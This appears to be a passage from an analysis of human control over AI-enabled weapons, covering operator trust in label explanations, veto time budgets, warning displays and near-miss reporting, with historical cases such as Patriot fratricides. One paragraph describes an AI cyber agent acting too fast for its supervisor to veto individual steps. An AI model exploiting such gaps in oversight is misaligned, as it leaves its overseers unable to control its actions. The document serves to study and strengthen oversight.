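Developers might have the munition display the reasons for each label beside it, such as "tracks and turret visible". CNAS urges program offices to think early about explanations for operators. But even if the displayed reasons accurately reflect how the model chose the label, they may make an operator more willing to accept a wrong one.

An experiment could find out, but only if it keeps two results apart. Imagine that soldiers judge 100 labels, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, first without explanations and then, with a fresh set, with them:

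| | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 10 | 78% |
| With explanations | 76 | 14 | 82% |

With the explanations, the soldiers made better decisions overall but approved 40% more wrong attacks. The overall results alone would support using the display, but the results for cases where the label was wrong matter more for a weapon used near civilians.

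Laboratory tasks also make errors common, because researchers need enough of them to count, and a participant who sees a mistake every few minutes stays alert. If the munition made a mistake in 1% of labels, an operator who judged one label a day would wait more than three months, on average, to see one. Participants are also rested, not under fire, and aware that the researcher has hidden mistakes for them to find. Students may also behave differently from soldiers. A good laboratory result is therefore probably an upper limit on how well operators will catch errors in the field.

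Accident inquiries examine how crews acted under real pressure, but only after a crew has failed, so they can't show how often other crews noticed the same fault and held their fire. Armies could learn more by running experiments during long exercises, with a few false labels that the soldiers don't expect.

### When a veto exists only on paper

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it is enough depends partly on time, because an operator can veto an action only if they have the time they need before the weapon reaches its point of no return.

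The invented munition flies at 50 metres a second. If it marks a vehicle and starts its dive 600 metres away, it will hit in 12 seconds. It needs 150 metres to turn away, which takes the last three seconds, so a veto must take effect within nine. The operator's side of the budget might look like this:

| Step | Operator watching one munition | Operator also watching a second screen |
|---|---|---|
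| Video reaches the screen | 1 second | 1 second |
| Operator notices the new label | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Operator examines the object | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Operator decides | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Command reaches the munition | 1 second | 1 second |
| Total | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |

An operator watching one munition can stop its dive with one second to spare. If he has another screen to watch, he is three seconds late, and his veto under the rules of engagement only makes him look responsible for the result. If he has to ask the battalion commander first, he will be late in both cases. The staff's rule of one munition in the air at a time does more to keep the veto usable than a better screen would.

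An average response time can hide how often operators are too slow. If they typically take eight seconds, some will need ten, and so will most at four in the morning. The brigade could measure this by putting false labels on 20 operators' screens during an exercise. If five of them take longer than nine seconds, the veto will fail about a quarter of the time even when the operator recognises the mistake.

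The brigade can give the operator more time by starting the dive farther away. From 1,000 metres, he would have 17 seconds, but the vehicle would look smaller at the start, so both he and the software would be working from a poorer image. Alternatively, the munition could circle until he approves the attack. This would give him as long as he likes, but the target might drive off.

Missile defence crews have less time to decide whether to fire. One type of Iraqi missile flew for three to four minutes and another for six to seven, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The radar has to detect and track the missile within that time, and the interceptor has to reach it, so the crew has only what remains. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriots to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley doubts that this is practical against ballistic missiles, and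 says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

The Army later gave crews a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but it avoids the problem the officer at Karbala ran into because the consent requirement has no exceptions. It slows engagements somewhat, and it doesn't make the operator any better informed.

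Operators may also fail to stop a weapon even when they have time. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea area. Word spread that the ship might be firing at its own side, but investigators found that the officer on watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports in *Five minutes of chaos*. People hesitate when the information is confusing and a missile might be coming, so crews need to practise stopping as well as firing.

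In the hypothetical attack on the radar, the team may not be able to supervise the cyber weapon at all, since they can't reach it inside a closed network. An AI agent with a working connection is only slightly easier to supervise. If it takes one step a second and a person needs ten seconds to understand a step, after a minute it will have taken 60 steps and its supervisor will have understood six. She can approve a list of permitted computers in advance and rely on the barrier around them, but she can't veto individual steps.

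### Warnings on the screen

An operator also needs to know when the weapon is operating outside the conditions it was tested in. The simplest display compares a few measurable conditions with those in the test report: hours since the last restart, type of ground, rain, time of day and software version. At Dhahran, a counter that turned red at 20 hours would have been enough to warn the crew. Such a display is cheap, and a crew can check it with a clock or by looking outside.

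Such a display shows only differences that somebody thought to list. A display based on the recognition model's own uncertainty might catch others, though the model's confidence scores were badly wrong on wet farmland. It would also give false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a detector might flag eight of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. That makes about 58 warnings, of which only about one in seven is real. Operators will soon dismiss such warnings without checking them, and a stricter detector that gives fewer alarms would also miss more errors.

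*Machine Failing* reports that the navigation system of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* showed fault messages in such a crowded display that crews ignored them. The ship's commander had grown used to running the system in a backup mode that removed some built-in safeguards and let crew members at different stations take over the steering. In 2017 the crew lost track of which station controlled what, and the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker, causing a collision that killed ten sailors. When the Navy later asked its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens.

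The Navy could have asked before it installed the system. CNAS recommends placing operators with developers early in a program, when changes cost least. Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit, worked that way on the tool that planned flights out of Kabul in 2021. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the programmers made several corrections within 12 hours, with advice from its users. A weapon is harder to correct than planning software, though, because each correction to the munition's recognition model would require new tests.

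### Logs and near misses

The Israeli data that exposed the clock fault came from recorders attached to the Patriots. American commanders had the same recorders but decided not to use them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. GAO does not report that this ever happened. The fear was reasonable with Scuds on the way, but it meant the Americans had to rely on Israel for the evidence. Records were thin again in 2003, and the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to determine exactly what had failed.

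Recorders also preserve evidence of near misses, in which the weapon would have wrongly engaged a target but someone or something stopped it. Pilots and Patriot operators knew before the war that Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. If testers had collected and counted those incidents, they might have had dozens of examples of the fault before it killed anyone.

Near misses are more useful when reports from different units are pooled. Suppose five brigades each fly the invented munition on 20 operations, and it encounters ten non-targets on each operation. If it wrongly dives at 1% of them, there will be about ten wrong dives. If operators stop half of those, there will be five near misses, or one for each brigade. Each brigade would attribute its own to bad luck. A tester who received all five reports, with the images, might notice that every vehicle was a water tanker with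 a long pipe on its roof, and could then test the munition against similar vehicles.

The office that receives a fault report also has to reply to the brigades. The Patriot office turned the Israeli data into corrected software in five days, but needed ten more to deliver it to Dhahran, and its warning about long run times did not specify a number of hours. A useful reply would be short, such as "Do not use near water tankers. Correction expected in three weeks." Somebody has to be on duty to write it, and the force has to accept that it will sometimes stop using a weapon because of what turns out to be a camera fault.

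Operators must also be willing to report close calls. An operator who stops a munition's dive with half a second to spare has done his job, but his report will show that he almost failed to. If his superiors treat the report as an admission of fault, the next operator will not report, and the testers will go on believing that the munition has had no problems.
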